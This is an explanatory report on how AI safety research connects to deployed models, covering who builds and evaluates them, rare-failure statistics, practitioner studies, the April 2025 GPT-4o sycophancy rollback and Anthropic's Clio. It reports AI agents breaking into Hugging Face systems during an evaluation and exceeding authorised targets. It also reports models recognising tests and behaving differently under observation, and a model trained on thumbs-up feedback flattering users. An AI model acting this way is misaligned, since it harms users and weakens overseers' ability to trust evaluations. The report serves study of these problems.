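# Tying AI safety research to deployed systems, and whether developers should build, ship and evaluate their own models

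## Who builds, ships and evaluates AI models

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to prevent the resulting harm. Much of it happens inside the companies that train and sell the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their staff write and run many of the tests for a new model, and use the results to help decide whether to sell it. Banks, hospitals, software firms and shops then use the model, and people there are often the first to see it fail at a real task.

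This creates two problems. Those people have no obvious way to pass what they see back to the researchers who could use it, and a company that judges the safety of a model it makes and sells has an interest in finding it safe.

### The roles

Suppose a furniture shop adds a chat assistant to its website. The assistant runs on a language model, which is software that has learned from a vast amount of text to write text and, more recently, to operate other programs. The model comes from a *developer*, an organisation that trains AI models. The shop is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses a model in a product or service. OpenAI is both, because it trains its own models and offers them through its chatbot, ChatGPT. Price lists and news reports tend to call anyone who writes software on top of a model a "developer", but in this report a firm that does only that is a deployer.

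A *practitioner* builds, runs, monitors or supports a deployed AI system and encounters its failures on the job. An example is an employee who reads an AI assistant's conversations every morning and corrects its instructions. A *third-party evaluator* tests a model or a developer's practices and is not part of that developer. An example is SecureBio, a non-profit that measures how much models know about dangerous biology.

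If the assistant promises a customer a refund that the shop does not give, and she buys a sofa because of the promise and loses her money, that is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused harm. If the employee spots the false promise and writes to her before she pays, it is a *near miss*, an event in which the system could have caused harm but did not. The model behaved identically in both cases, so a near miss can teach a researcher as much as an incident, though outsiders are much less likely to hear of it.

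### One model from training to use

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI described it in two public documents. These are the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and a longer technical report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report of test results that a developer often publishes alongside a new model.

The first stage is training, in which the model learns from a large body of data and then from reinforcement learning, where a training program rewards it for good results. The developer has almost all the available knowledge about this stage, including what data went in, how the model's behaviour changed, and which problems staff noticed and patched. Outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to publish. The Astra card's chapter on data and training is about one page long, in a document of more than seventy.

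The next stage, which partly overlaps with the previous one, is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before anyone outside has access. The card's chapter on internal deployment fills less than a page, but the stage still yields a good deal of evidence. OpenAI devotes a separate, longer section to forecasting misbehaviour from a simulation of internal traffic on Codex, its coding agent (an agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). The AI commentator Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that for the GPT-6.2 models, which followed in November, OpenAI applied controls to its own staff's use similar to those on outside use. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), many OpenAI employees turn first to GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the pair, for both technical and non-technical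 work. A developer's own staff therefore meet a model's faults in practical work before anyone else does. Very few outsiders can observe this, though embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal systems, are a recent exception.

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the developer ships it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle in which researchers give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, the developer fixes what it can, and testing repeats until someone decides on release. The Astra card covers, among other things, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), false statements, and deception of users.

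Outsiders also took part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluator Apollo Research ran alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. The card has roughly two pages on the institute's tests and less than one on Apollo's. SecureBio tested Astra's biology capabilities, and NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Short windows seem to be normal. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

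By the end of this stage, developers, outside evaluators and the public know different amounts about the test results. Each outside evaluator has its own results and whatever the developer showed it. The developer has its own results and normally sees the outsiders' findings too. The public has the card, which can give little detail about how testers reached a result, according to NPR. Developers also lack information about one another. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors work to comparable standards.

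Then the developer ships the model, which means making it available to customers or the public. OpenAI released Astra in steps, starting with a limited set of organisations on the first day. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow over the coming days, along with companies using the model through Amazon's cloud service or OpenAI's API (a connection that lets one firm's software send requests to another's). Shipping gives the developer new evidence, because users report faults. The Astra card includes a test of how often the model makes false statements in cases that users had flagged.

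The last stage is use inside another company's product. On launch day, the makers of Devin, a software-engineering agent, connected Astra to Devin's harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools, instructions and permissions. They had already run the combination on a private benchmark and reported excellent results in a testimonial that OpenAI printed in its launch announcement. The testimonial is weak evidence about quality because launch announcements are unlikely to include bad results. It does show that a deployer also tests the model, on its own tasks and in a setting the developer did not build.

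From then on, the deployer knows the real tasks, the customers' complaints, the harness settings, and whether the work was any good once somebody relied on it. But it usually knows little about the training and has seen only the published test results. How much the two companies tell each other depends on their contract and on whether anybody thinks to ask.

The stages repeat quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, about eleven weeks after Astra's. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that the new models were available in Microsoft's office and programming assistants within days. If a deployer takes months to understand a fault, the developer may already have replaced the model.

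### Two questions that people run together

Having the organisation that builds a model also ship it raises questions about commercial pressure and about what a developer learns from customers. If the same organisation also judges whether the model is safe, there are separate questions about conflict of interest and about who has the skill and access to test it properly. Critics often combine these issues into a single complaint, which is understandable because the largest developers both ship and evaluate their own models.

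With Astra, OpenAI built, shipped and evaluated its own model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time. That may well be a real improvement, but OpenAI trained the model, wrote the test, and published the score in the announcement that put the model on sale. Objecting to the score's place in a sales announcement raises the question of whether safety research should be tied to deployed systems, and doubting the score raises the question of whether developers should evaluate their own models.

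In practice, a developer can give different answers on building, shipping and evaluating its own models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build an AI far more capable than people without selling anything along the way. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that he said at the time that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence, and that it would "not do anything else up until then". The company says on its website that this insulates it from short-term commercial pressure. The same statement commits it to keeping safety ahead of capability but doesn't mention an outside evaluator. On the public evidence, then, the company plans to evaluate its own models but not to ship any until it has built safe superintelligence.

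Conversely, a developer could sell its models and leave their evaluation to someone else, but no large developer has done this. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require third-party evaluation for large developers.

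Evaluating a model involves designing a test, running it, and deciding what to do about the result, and these jobs can fall to different organizations. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with design and distinguishes four possible developers of a test: a government, a government working with contractors, a third party funded by a grant, and the AI company itself. It adds that the boundary between developing a test and conducting it is sometimes blurred. A company could still run a test that a government wrote. The decision about what to do has mostly stayed with the developer. OpenAI, for example, made its own decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026.

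Refusing to ship a model doesn't settle the second question either. A model that is never sold can still do damage from inside the developer, and somebody has to judge that risk too. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an evaluation, with no customer involved.

### Types of organisation

| Type | Examples | Builds or ships | Who judges safety | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
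| Developer that builds, ships and evaluates | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Both | Mainly the company itself | All three have recently released new models |
| Developer founded to build without early products | Safe Superintelligence | Builds; has shipped nothing | The company, on its public statement | About $8 billion raised; no model, product or paper |
| Non-profit research developer | LawZero | Builds for research and for oversight of other AI systems | LawZero, in a safety case it published | New public funding from Canada and Germany |
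| Evaluator that ships no frontier model | METR, Apollo Research | Neither | Tests other organisations' models | Both have worked on developers' recent models |
| Deployer that trains no frontier model | A bank or shop that runs a purchased model | Ships a product around the model | Relies on the developer's tests; may check its own product | Buys access from a developer or through a cloud company |

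A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In *AI #195*, Zvi lists the newest releases as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it now also answers to stock-market investors.

Safe Superintelligence could move to another row of the table before long. Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July 2026, and Sutskever said in an interview that even his direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. A rumoured August launch did not happen, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives an 8% chance that the company releases or announces anything before 2027. Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case, but research-led AI companies without a commercial product are fairly common. Singh, in *What are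 AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 such research-led companies founded over two years, of which fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own, and to monitor AI agents that do pursue them. LawZero's announcement puts the public funding from Canada and Germany at "up to" 300 million, which BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* gives in Canadian dollars. LawZero says that being a non-profit shields it from market and government pressure, but large government grants will test that claim. LawZero also assesses its own work. It produced the formal argument for Scientist AI's safety, which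 it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

The evaluators are separate from developers but still have ties to them. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded what became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), partly because, she told Time, she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. According to NPR, METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. It does get free use of their models, and it concedes that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

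### Why practitioners matter to both questions

Tests by developers and by outside evaluators are both limited by being designed in advance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. A test of a model alone leaves out the harness, the permissions and the customer. Including them adds sources of variation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

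A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which makes a good score harder to interpret. Zvi concludes that future versions will always be aware of evaluation unless OpenAI changes course, but that goes well beyond what a comparison of two models can show.

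Practitioners see how a model behaves in real use rather than in tests, and what happens afterwards. The shop employee knows that the refund promise was false, that a customer believed it, and that it appeared only after someone changed the assistant's instructions on Friday. Neither OpenAI nor SecureBio could have produced that record. But the employee cannot tell whether the model or Friday's instructions caused the fault, and she sees only one shop out of thousands.

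Shipping a model gives its developer a record of how the model behaves in use. Without customers, the developer has only what its own staff notice. Evaluators inside or outside the developer will need that record, which currently belongs to the company that ships the model.

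## What practitioners see that pre-release tests miss

Some failures appear only after a model is deployed. Many are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch, and others depend on a setting that the testers did not reproduce.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model invents a refund policy in one of every 100,000 conversations. If its developer tests it on a random sample of 1,000 conversations like those it will have with users, the chance of seeing the failure is about 1% (1 − 0.99999^1,000). If the model then handles 10 million conversations a day, it will invent a policy about 100 times a day.

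The same calculation can be run backwards to find how high the true failure rate, p, could still be after n independent tests with no failures. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the highest remaining p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

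The table applies this to a model with 10 million conversations a day.

| Tests, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 100 |

These bounds depend on assumptions that real tests often break. The tests must be independent. If a developer writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 20 times, the 1,000 results may carry little more information than 50 would, so the bound could be close to 3/50, or 6%, instead of 0.3%. The person or program marking the answers must also catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The failure rate must stay the same after release, but it may change if a deployer rewrites the assistant's instructions. The tests must also be representative of real use, which is probably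 the hardest condition to meet because the developer has to guess how people will use the assistant before they have it.

Testers are more likely to find a rare fault if they know which questions trigger it. Suppose the invented refunds occur only when customers ask about discontinued products. One conversation in 1,000 is about a discontinued product, and the model gets one in 100 of those wrong. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but 300 tests about discontinued products would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. To estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, the developer would also need to know how common such questions are. The shop's staff are likely to know which questions cause trouble and how often customers ask them, which is one reason for building tests from real usage.

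### How the setting changes the result

Other failures are common in one setting and absent in another, so running more of the same tests won't reveal them.

Task length is one reason tests miss failures. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step and nobody corrects it, it has about a 10% chance of at least one error in 10 steps and a 63% chance in 100. These figures assume independent errors, but in practice an early mistake may stay in the conversation and lead to more, so the real figures could be worse.

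*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how companies run agents. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilot use, and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. In the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, 68% of systems run for at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% for fewer than five. Teams also give agents read-only access or require an expert to approve each action. A pre-release test of a model working alone can therefore overstate the product's danger as well as understate it. The step limits may have loosened since 2025, as agents have become able to work for longer.

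Problems also come from the software connected to a model. A deployer that reaches a model through an API may not get all the safeguards that surround the same model in the developer's own app. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that safety then becomes the deployer's job, and that there is little or no published research on how widely or how well deployers do it. An upgrade can also make a particular product worse, even if the new model beats the old one on every test the developer runs. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed keep an old model running beside its replacement because the new one breaks workflows that they had fitted to the old one's behaviour.

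One practitioner interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) was building speech recognition for children in several rural areas. The team had to work with local organisations to collect recordings of the accents there, and retrained the model on a wider range of accents. A good average accuracy score for the original model would have given little warning that it handled those accents poorly.

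Pre-release tests can also miss how people use a system. Another of Gao's interviewees described people using software for medical purposes for which it wasn't certified. Even when people use a system as intended, they may not ask the clear, complete questions that a test contains. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) cites research by Bean and colleagues on language models that score almost perfectly on medical benchmarks but become less accurate when ordinary users are involved. She also reports, from her own earlier work, that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in the interaction between people and AI systems, while under 10% of safety evaluations covered such harms in 2024. The second figure needs caution because she credits it to a paper from 2023.

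### Evaluation awareness

The arithmetic above assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the 3/n bound from 1,000 clean results covers only its behaviour under observation.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to say which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

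Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not wonder about it unprompted. They also had to use publicly available transcripts, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. In a separate experiment on real coding sessions, models mistook even the most natural-looking set for tests in roughly 40% to 60% of judgements. A model in real use may therefore sometimes behave as though somebody is testing it.

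Evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discourage it from stating that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios meant to tempt it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues worked with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They added or removed statements about being in a test and saw at most small effects on the models' answers. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it does, so deleting the statements may leave the recognition in place.

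*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily models complied with requests under different conditions of apparent observation. Only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1%. A 1% gap is small for everyday faults, but a gap far below that could entirely hide a serious failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, and an experiment of ordinary size could not detect it.

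The problem has already affected at least one safety assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a third-party evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model's outputs identified the situation as a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Test awareness could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it detects a simulation and concludes that its actions have no consequences.

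### What practitioners worry about, and what goes wrong

People who run deployed systems should be able to fill some of these gaps in testing. Gao and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between practitioners' concerns and the public record of incidents. The practitioners they studied were downstream developers, who build software on models that somebody else trained. They analysed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners (not the same 86 as in Pan's study), and categorised 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. An incident could fall into more than one category.

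| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, of 16 | Average importance in the survey, 1 to 5 | Share of the 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of data used to adapt a model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Handling and storage of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
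| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The survey ranking is nearly the reverse of the incident ranking. Gao and colleagues conclude that practitioners pay too little attention to misuse and over-reliance, as when an employer lets software dismiss staff without a human check. That may be right, but the survey scores differ by only about a third of a point, and respondents rated everything as important. The incident database also depends on what people outside a company can see. A newspaper can much more easily report that a chatbot insulted a customer than what was in its training data, so some of the reversal probably reflects what outsiders can see rather than bad judgement by practitioners.

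The samples also limit what anyone can conclude. The survey respondents came from a paid online panel, and nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind current models. Many of the incidents involved computer vision, including self-driving cars, while most survey respondents had worked on language software.

Both studies suggest that practitioners never record much of what they know in a form that researchers could reuse. In Gao's interviews, nine of 16 practitioners described collecting users' feedback about failures, and seven described monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. In Pan's case studies, 15 of 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on comparisons between versions, users' feedback and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered Pan's question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checking.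 An expert who rejects a bad answer protects the customer, but unless she writes down why she rejected it, the next team has to find the same fault for itself.

### How little published research concerns deployment

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure how much research deals with problems of this kind. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. About 1,200 of the papers concerned safety or reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. These areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted nine company papers on medical uses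 and six on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which were not about safety. Safety and reliability papers made up about 16% of the companies' output, so deployment may be a larger part of the safety work than 4% suggests, though the categories overlap only partly. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words. When Strauss and colleagues had AI models read the abstracts of papers on testing and evaluation, the models classed roughly 15% to 35% as dealing substantially with problems after release. The count also leaves out system cards, where developers now publish some of this evidence, such as the Astra test drawn from false statements that users had flagged. It does not cover research since March 2025.

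Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts hypothetical future catastrophes ahead of present harms. But university researchers, who have no product to protect, still devoted only 6% of their papers to these areas, which complicates that explanation. A shortage of data is probably part of the reason, as Strauss and colleagues also argue. Companies hold the logs of what deployed systems do, while outsiders rely on press reports and small collections of published conversations.

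### Safety as a property of the whole system

In another version of the furniture shop's refund problem, the assistant repeats the refund policy in its instructions word for word. On Friday the finance department changes the policy, as it is entitled to, and the payment software applies the new rules at once. The employee updates the assistant's instructions on Monday, as scheduled. A customer who buys a sofa on Saturday because of the old policy loses her money, even though the model, the software and the employee all did what they were supposed to do. No test of the model could have found this problem, because it came from the delay between the two updates.

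Engineers who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long argued that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, including the people and the organisation, and that it emerges from how the parts interact. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common performance score for AI models). They accept that good results on tests of fairness, robustness or alignment are necessary for a responsible design, but they regard these results as facts about a component, which cannot establish that the product around it is safe.

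One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for well over a year. A deployer makes a similar mistake if it relies on a developer's test results after changing the model's tools, permissions and users.

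The systems view is hard to put into practice because a model may be used in thousands of products, and nobody can examine them all. Testing the model once takes much less work, and it makes sense for some hazards. For instance, if a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, that ability is present in every product that uses the model, although each product's safeguards may differ. The systems argument is strongest for failures that depend on permissions, timing and who checks what. Developers can test for some of these failures with realistic simulations, but only a deployer knows its own arrangements in detail.

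### What practitioners are unlikely to see

Practitioners' experience is good evidence about frequent failures but, unless somebody pools it, poor evidence about rare ones, so practitioners should not set the whole research agenda. A shop whose assistant has 200 conversations a day would wait 500 days, on average, to see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The 100 failures a day in the earlier example would be spread across many deployers, and each might dismiss its single case as a fluke.

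Whether practitioners notice a failure depends on more than how often it occurs. One team in Pan's study runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment, and learns about some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Other failures may not be visible to anyone on the spot. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used the past cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, the model systematically underestimated their needs. A clinician looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing, since the pattern appears only in a comparison across many patients. Practitioners would find it harder still to catch a model that deliberately concealed its behaviour.

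Practitioners also tend to report what their job makes them responsible for. In Pan's survey, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Interviewed teams put the quality of results ahead of security. De Miguel Velazquez argues that employers and the media also shape what practitioners regard as harm, although her paper only proposes the study that would test this. Researchers can also limit what practitioners report. When Gao's interviewees brought up superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures. That was reasonable for a study of everyday engineering, but it means the study isn't evidence that practitioners don't worry about catastrophes.

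Experience with deployed models is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, even when everyone shares it. Suppose a model runs for 1,000 days without a disaster. By the 3/n rule, that record is still consistent with a risk of up to 0.3% a day, which would make the chance of a disaster within a year about two in three. The true risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone isn't enough to establish that. Developers also usually change or replace a model within 1,000 days, and the old model's record is only limited evidence about the new one.

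Kroll and colleagues go too far in the opposite direction when they reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI. Their own field exists partly to identify losses before they happen. They observe that in many famous disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew about the danger beforehand but the organisation failed to act. Their field's methods could also apply to an AI system that nobody has yet seen cause serious harm.

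Researchers have to look for the most serious failures themselves rather than wait for complaints. A shop employee is unlikely to report that a model can help someone design a pathogen, because she has no reason to ask it, and a report from someone who found out in practice might come too late.

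## How a failure in use becomes a research question

A failure helps researchers only if somebody notices it, records it and gets it to people who can reproduce it. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant tells a customer that she can return a discontinued sofa for a full refund, when the shop's policy allows only an exchange. Several people have to pass on a report of that mistake before it can help improve the model, and the report can get lost at any step.

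### From the shop to the developer and back

The employee who reads the conversations notices the mistake because she knows the policy. She will probably apologise to the customer and add a line to the assistant's instructions. Both are right for the shop, but changing the instructions erases the conditions that produced the failure unless she saved them first. She is more likely to keep a screenshot of the bad answer than a useful record, which would contain the whole conversation, the date, the exact model version, the instructions in force at the time, and whatever the shop's product database returned to the assistant.

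Next, she has to report it. She tells her manager, who may tell the software firm that built the assistant, which may tell the cloud company that sells it access to the model, which may tell the developer. Everyone in this chain has a reason not to pass the report on. The conversation contains a customer's name and address, the manager would rather not publicize a mistake, and the software firm may expect to be blamed. Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures among the preconditions for disaster that are widespread in information technology.

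If the report does reach the developer, someone there has to sort it from all the others. One wrong refund looks trivial and looks like a fault in the shop's instructions, which it may well be. That person would suspect the model only after seeing similar reports from other shops, which may not have sent any. Confidence in the product also makes reports easier to dismiss. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues say people discounted the incidents because of overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators.

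A researcher who takes up the report then tries to reproduce the failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get both good and bad answers. If the model is wrong about discontinued products one time in 100, a researcher who asks 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the error (1 − 0.99^20), and may close the report as a one-off. Asking several hundred times costs very little, but it can reproduce the failure only if the employee's record includes the instructions and the database result.

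To find the cause, the researcher changes one thing at a time. If the error disappears under another shop's instructions, the furniture shop can probably fix it alone. If it persists under many sets of instructions and gets worse with a newer version of the model, training is the more likely cause. Anyone with access to the model can run these experiments, but only the developer can inspect the training data and rewards. An outsider can therefore often show what a model does without learning why.

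The researcher also has to turn one bad conversation into a test by writing several hundred variations, with other products, other policies and customers who argue back, and keeping some of them out of training. If the developer tests the model on the same cases used to train it, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned those cases.

The fix might be a retrained model, a filter, or advice to deployers about the instructions they give the model. Pan and colleagues found that some deployers keep running an old model after its replacement comes out, so the fix may not reach the shop. Often nobody tells the employee what happened to her report, which gives her little reason to send another.

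### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The path is much shorter when the person who notices the problem works for the developer, but the developer can still override the warning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and in far more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

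OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each response. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

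Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update with prepared sets of questions, safety tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results of the prepared tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

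The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure whether or not it had become more useful. The testers' judgement didn't depend on this feedback, so it deserved more weight than it got.

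Still, the testers had not given the company much to act on, because a feeling that something is off doesn't identify what will go wrong, how often, or for whom. If they had saved a dozen conversations in which the model praised a foolish plan, a colleague might have turned them into a test before the launch. OpenAI's accounts also leave out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell from this case how far a developer should trust such hunches.

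The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many people even in a few days.

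OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on checks more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first account "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good outage post-mortem (Willison, 2025), the report engineers write after a service goes down. The second account is unusually candid, but it is still the company's own version of events.

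### Finding patterns in millions of conversations

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so good test results were weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. One way to find problems that nobody has thought to test for is to look for patterns in what users do. Staff can't read millions of messages a day, and users would have good reason to object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding these patterns, in which AI models read the conversations and staff normally see only summaries of large groups of them.

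Clio works in five stages. A model first extracts facts about each conversation, including a short description of what the user wanted. Clio then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the standard k-means algorithm sorts them into groups. Next, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. Finally, staff explore the result on a map or as a tree. At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

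To protect privacy, Clio prompts the models to leave out private details when they describe a conversation or summarise a group. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains something private. Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check these steps on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the group summaries. The checking model was 98% accurate on a difficult set of examples, but it could miss the same things as the models it was checking. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges its protections with an attack meant to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

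Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the user's requests from a long conversation.

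When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy figures therefore don't apply to safety investigations, where Anthropic has found some of the most useful patterns with Clio. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

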